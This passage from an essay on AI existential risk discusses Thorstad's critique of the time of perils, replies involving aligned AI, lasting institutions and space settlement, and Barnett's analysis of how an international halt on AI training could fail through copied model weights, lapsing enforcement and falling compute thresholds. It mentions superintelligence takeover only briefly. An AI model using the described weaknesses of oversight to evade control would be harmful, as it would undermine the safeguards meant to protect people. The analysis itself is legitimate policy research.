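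This would be very intrusive. In Bostrom's illustration, everybody wears a device that sends video and sound to computers, which alert human officers to suspicious behavior. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of the world's income. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are unimportant.

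AGI fits different parts of Bostrom's account at different times. While only a few states and companies can build it, the main problem is that they have strong incentives to go ahead despite the risk, and an agreement among them might be enough. If AGI becomes cheap to build, states would have to watch individuals as well. The problem would then be worse than with homemade bombs, because someone could build an unsafe AGI through carelessness, without wanting to destroy anything.

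### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad asks why anybody should expect the risk to fall so far. He begins with a model that assumes every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is four centuries like the present one, and at 0.1% it is 999. Thorstad shows that removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk, without affecting later centuries, is worth exactly *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century. Even removing all of the risk is worth only one extra century, whether the risk was high or low, because humanity faces the same danger in the next century.

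The result changes if the risk falls sharply after a perilous period. The table gives his figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value, when the risk during the period is 20% per century.

| Risk per century afterwards | Period lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
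| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The value is large only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive the first day.

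He doubts the later risk will be so low. People who think the present is very dangerous usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. On its own, that reasoning suggests the risk will rise.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the opposite. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, which he finds short on detail. For example, international unity might lead a country with 5% of the world's population to act for everybody. It would then care about twenty times as many people, so its concern about extinction might grow twentyfold. Thorstad thinks that is far less than the change a pessimist needs.

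The second reason comes from a 2020 growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As a society in the model becomes richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The risk first rises and then falls toward zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that consumption causes the danger in the model, while the greatest fears concern technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a method of deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to send them toward it. The model's good outcome also requires people to allocate resources optimally, which countries rarely do when most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations.

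The third reason is space settlement. It would help protect against asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at about one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six, with most of the rest coming from people and their inventions. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth.

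These arguments concern how much the long-term future adds to the value of reducing risk. Anyone who wants to avoid being killed by an AI in the next twenty years has a reason to prevent that even if another danger follows. The arguments still matter for the strict definition of a pivotal act, because its billion-year test depends on the later risk.

A pivotal act is also supposed to lower risk beyond a single century. Thorstad models acts that lower the risk in every century. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting all future risk by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries. By the same formula, a cut of 99.9% would be worth almost 5,000 centuries. He notes that removing the risk forever would have infinite value in this model, but says he knows of no proposal that could do it. Defenders of pivotal acts believe that an aligned AI could come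 close. Thorstad leaves that argument aside because it raises too many separate questions about AI.

### What might keep the risk low

The strongest reply is the one he left aside. *Charting the precipice*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, describes a view fairly common among people who worry about AI, that most of today's existential risk comes from misaligned AI. On this view, aligned AI wouldn't be a threat itself and would probably deal with the other threats, so the risk would fall far enough to end the time of perils. Rethink Priorities thinks a low credence is reasonable for at least one version of the hypothesis.

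This reply depends on the aligned system keeping the danger under control. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence confers, and that a superintelligence makes other dangerous technologies easier to create. An AI that does what its owner wants could help the owner design a weapon, so alignment to somebody's wishes isn't enough to keep the danger low. The AI would also have to refuse such requests, or its owners would have to prevent everyone else from using a similar system destructively.

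A second reply is that institutions can be made to last. Thorstad doubts that an institution founded today could still be reducing risk in millions of years, which seems right for institutions that people run. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, argues that AGI would change this because people could give an AGI the task of enforcing a constitution. The AGI could keep copies of itself in many places and compare them with the original to check that its goals hadn't changed. Forethought thinks that an arrangement like this could last indefinitely, and that a permanent settlement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

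Forethought also gives a better version of the argument from space. Star systems may be easy to defend against much stronger attackers because they are so far apart. A catastrophe in one might then leave the others unharmed, though Forethought itself is concerned that whoever settles a system first might keep it forever. Widespread settlement might come soon after AGI. Without AGI it would probably take many millennia, and until settlement is widespread, it would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

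Permanent protection can do more harm than the danger it removes. In one of Forethought's examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would lower the value of all future civilization by 5%. On those figures, accepting the risk is better, since a 99% chance of the full value is worth more than a guaranteed 95% of it.

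All three replies, at least in their strongest forms, depend on the technology that creates the danger. A superintelligence can't make the world safe until somebody has built one safely, and AGI also makes the permanent institutions and the early settlement of other stars plausible. Ord mentions that humanity may reach a technological ceiling, after which there are no new dangers to invent. Even then, people would first have to invent the dangerous things below the ceiling, including AGI, unless they had found a way to leave AGI out.

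MIRI's stable period doesn't require any of these permanent solutions at the start, because it is meant to end. Human institutions might be able to protect it for some decades. With a 0.1% risk of failure each year, they would have a 90% chance of protecting it for a century, but with a 1% risk the chance would be 37%.

The same model gives a rule for when to stop waiting, if people care only about the chance of a good outcome. Suppose they think a superintelligence built now would have an 80% chance of turning out well, and another year of research would raise this to 80.4%, a relative gain of 0.5%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the hazard for that year is below about 0.5%. So if the protection is worse, people should take the final step sooner, when they are less ready.

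### How the danger could return

Protection can fail because somebody evades it, because enforcement stops, or because the danger changes. In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, and sorts the possible failures by how easily people could reverse them. He considers the damage reversible if countries refuse inspections, nobody enforces the rules, or AI companies gain too much political influence. He thinks recovery would be difficult once AI chips have spread too widely to track, and almost impossible once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model.

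A trained model is hard to contain because anyone with access can copy the file, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. Developers might need tens of thousands of chips for training but only a few to run each copy. A government that deleted its copy couldn't prove to its rivals that no others remained. Successful evasion is therefore harder to undo than most treaty violations. Inspectors who find a secret reactor can close it, but a secret model may already have been copied elsewhere.

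The enforcing body could also weaken gradually. Governments change, and officials and the public may see less need for inspections after years without a disaster. A halt with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has only a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. But if governments restore the halt in time to prevent a catastrophe after nine out of ten collapses, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.2% a year, and the chance of avoiding one for fifty years is about 90%. A body that people can repair may therefore protect them better than one that rarely fails but can't recover.

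How much time they have for repairs depends on what has accumulated during the halt. If chips are plentiful and researchers already know how to train better systems, developers could build something dangerous soon after the rules lapse. The hazard could then be higher than before the halt.

New technology could also reopen the period even if everyone obeys the rules. Somebody might find a very different way to build AI that needs much less computing power. Current systems can already do better on some tasks when developers let them run longer, so a model that seemed safe when regulators approved it may not stay safe. A danger unrelated to AI, such as an engineered disease, wouldn't reopen MIRI's acute risk period in the strict sense, but it could destroy humanity or damage governments so badly that they stopped enforcing AI rules.

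### Why a fixed limit on computing power weakens

Most proposals for a halt would limit the computing power used to train an AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and monitor those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly four times the 10^24 limit.

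The computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms. Barnett reports estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks the trend directly by finding newer models that match the estimated capabilities of older ones and comparing the computing power used to train them. Chips also become cheaper, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, so inspectors have to watch a growing amount of hardware to catch the same kind of project.

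Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^27 FLOP today, though nobody knows the real figure. The table shows how long it would take the same system to fit under each of the draft agreement's limits if the limits never changed.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Below the ban (1,000-fold fall) | Below monitoring (100,000-fold fall) |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.1 | 72 years | 121 years |
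| By a factor of 1.5 | 17 years | 28 years |
| By a factor of 3 | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| By a factor of 60 | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

At the lowest rate that Barnett reports, a halt with fixed limits would fall well short of the decades that MIRI thinks people may need. The failure could also be hard to see coming, because early success might persuade people that the limit works. If the hazard under a fixed limit starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every three years, humanity has an 89% chance of getting through the first fifteen years but less than a 1% chance of getting through thirty.

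Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that they allow for periodic revisions. But each reduction would bring more ordinary research and more computers under control. The draft agreement already requires monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If somebody could train a dangerous system on one consumer graphics card, governments would have to monitor millions of private computers. Barnett thinks limits on computing power would probably become infeasible then.

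Some evidence suggests that the erosion would be slower during a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement in algorithms may come from growth in computing power. Two changes, a new kind of neural network and a better balance between model size and training data, could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and both help more as training runs get larger. If so, a limit on computing power would also slow progress in algorithms, and the rows of the table with slower rates would be more realistic. But the evidence is partly extrapolation, covers only the first stage of training language models, and doesn't rule out a discovery that helps small training runs.

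Barnett favors restricting research as well as chips, and the draft agreement would do both. He thinks a halt can't last more than a few months without some limits on research. These would be harder to check, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell what a researcher is thinking about. But at present only a small number of people can advance the most capable systems, so a government might find it hard to recruit many of them into a secret program without anyone noticing.

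That advantage disappears if AI systems can do the research themselves. Improving algorithms is the kind of intellectual work that AI might automate fairly early, and interviews with human researchers wouldn't reveal what the AI systems were doing. The draft agreement is meant to stop development before such systems exist. A halt that began afterwards would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, and would probably last much less time under the same limits on chips.
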